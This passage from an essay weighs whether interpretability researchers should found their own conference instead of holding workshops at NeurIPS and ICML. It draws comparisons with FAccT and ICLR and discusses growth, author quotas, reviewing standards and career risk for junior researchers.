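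Growth this fast makes it hard to choose a venue in advance. FAccT picks its general chairs and location about two years ahead, but at its recent rate its submissions take about four and a half years to double. The workshop's submissions have been doubling in a little over nine months. Organizers booking two years ahead would have to choose a venue without knowing whether submissions would stay near 800 or, if growth continued at this rate, reach about 4,700.

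Another argument for leaving is continuity. The interpretability workshop has to be selected again each time, and NeurIPS 2026 lists no workshop with its name. A permanent conference could also keep track of authors from year to year. Publishing the names on rejected papers, as Arditi and colleagues suggest, would do more good there, because people who repeatedly submit careless work would get a reputation for it. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* limits how many papers each author may submit in a calendar year. The limit is two for someone who writes alone and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors, and it doubles for active reviewers. A workshop could set a limit for a single edition, but an annual quota requires an institution that continues from year to year.

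Supporters also point to deep learning, whose researchers had a workshop at NeurIPS before ICLR existed. They still had one there after ICLR first met in 2013. The workshop book of NIPS (2014) lists "Deep Learning and Representation Learning" for December 2014, in the same programme as the first FAT/ML. Fairness researchers later did much the same, starting a conference and keeping a workshop at NeurIPS. The comparison is therefore a better argument for having both a conference and a workshop than for moving out.

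ICLR's later growth is also a poor guide to how large an interpretability conference could get. ICLR could become a general conference because deep learning became the usual approach to most problems in machine learning. Silva and Oduro counted 687 ICLR papers in 2020 and 3,703 in 2025. Interpretability researchers study models that other people build, so FAccT is probably a better guide unless explaining a model becomes a routine part of building one.

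FAccT is a poor guide in another respect. Lawyers and sociologists had little chance of publishing at NIPS in 2014, so they benefited from a conference that welcomed them, whereas interpretability researchers already publish in main tracks. Of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, nearly all of which are from general conferences, 761 are mainly about interpretability, more than on any other safety topic.

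Interpretability researchers would also lose visitors who come to ICML for something else. That matters for safety because interpretability methods help only if the developers of new models use them, and many of those developers go to ICML anyway.

Regional meetings and special tracks are less drastic ways to get more space than starting a new conference. NEMI, the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop, held its third edition at Boston University in August 2026, mainly for researchers in the region. Meetings like this let students present their work without traveling abroad. A special track like AAAI's would give interpretability papers specialist reviewers and formal publication while keeping their authors at the main conference with researchers from other fields.

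### When separation works

A publisher is the easiest requirement to meet. FAT* had one for its first 17 papers and SaTML had one from its first edition, but EAAMO has remained small despite having one. A steady supply of submissions is harder to secure, and a few years of very fast growth don't prove that a workshop has it. FAccT drew on several workshop series at once, which made it less dependent on any one of them. An interpretability conference could also invite several groups, such as the older communities that work on explanations for doctors and judges, and the language-processing researchers who already have BlackboxNLP. But these groups would need a reason to give up venues that suit them.

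The new conference would also need to judge papers differently from NeurIPS. FAccT's reviewers can accept a legal argument or a set of interviews that a machine learning reviewer might not know how to assess. An interpretability conference could most obviously apply a stricter test of whether an explanation is true and give more credit to replications and negative results. The 2024 workshop invited some of this work, and NeurIPS now invites some of it to its Evaluations and Datasets track. If most papers would get the same verdict from either set of reviewers, a new conference would mainly add another submission deadline.

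Career risk is probably the biggest obstacle. Even at FAccT, with ACM's backing and four years of proceedings, people told Laufer and colleagues that they worried about how being associated with the conference might affect junior researchers. A law scholar can present at FAccT and still publish in a law journal, so the risk is small. An interpretability student would have to give a new conference a paper that might have got into NeurIPS, and hope that employers value it as highly. Senior researchers can more safely take that risk first, and if they don't send their best papers, students have little reason to send theirs.
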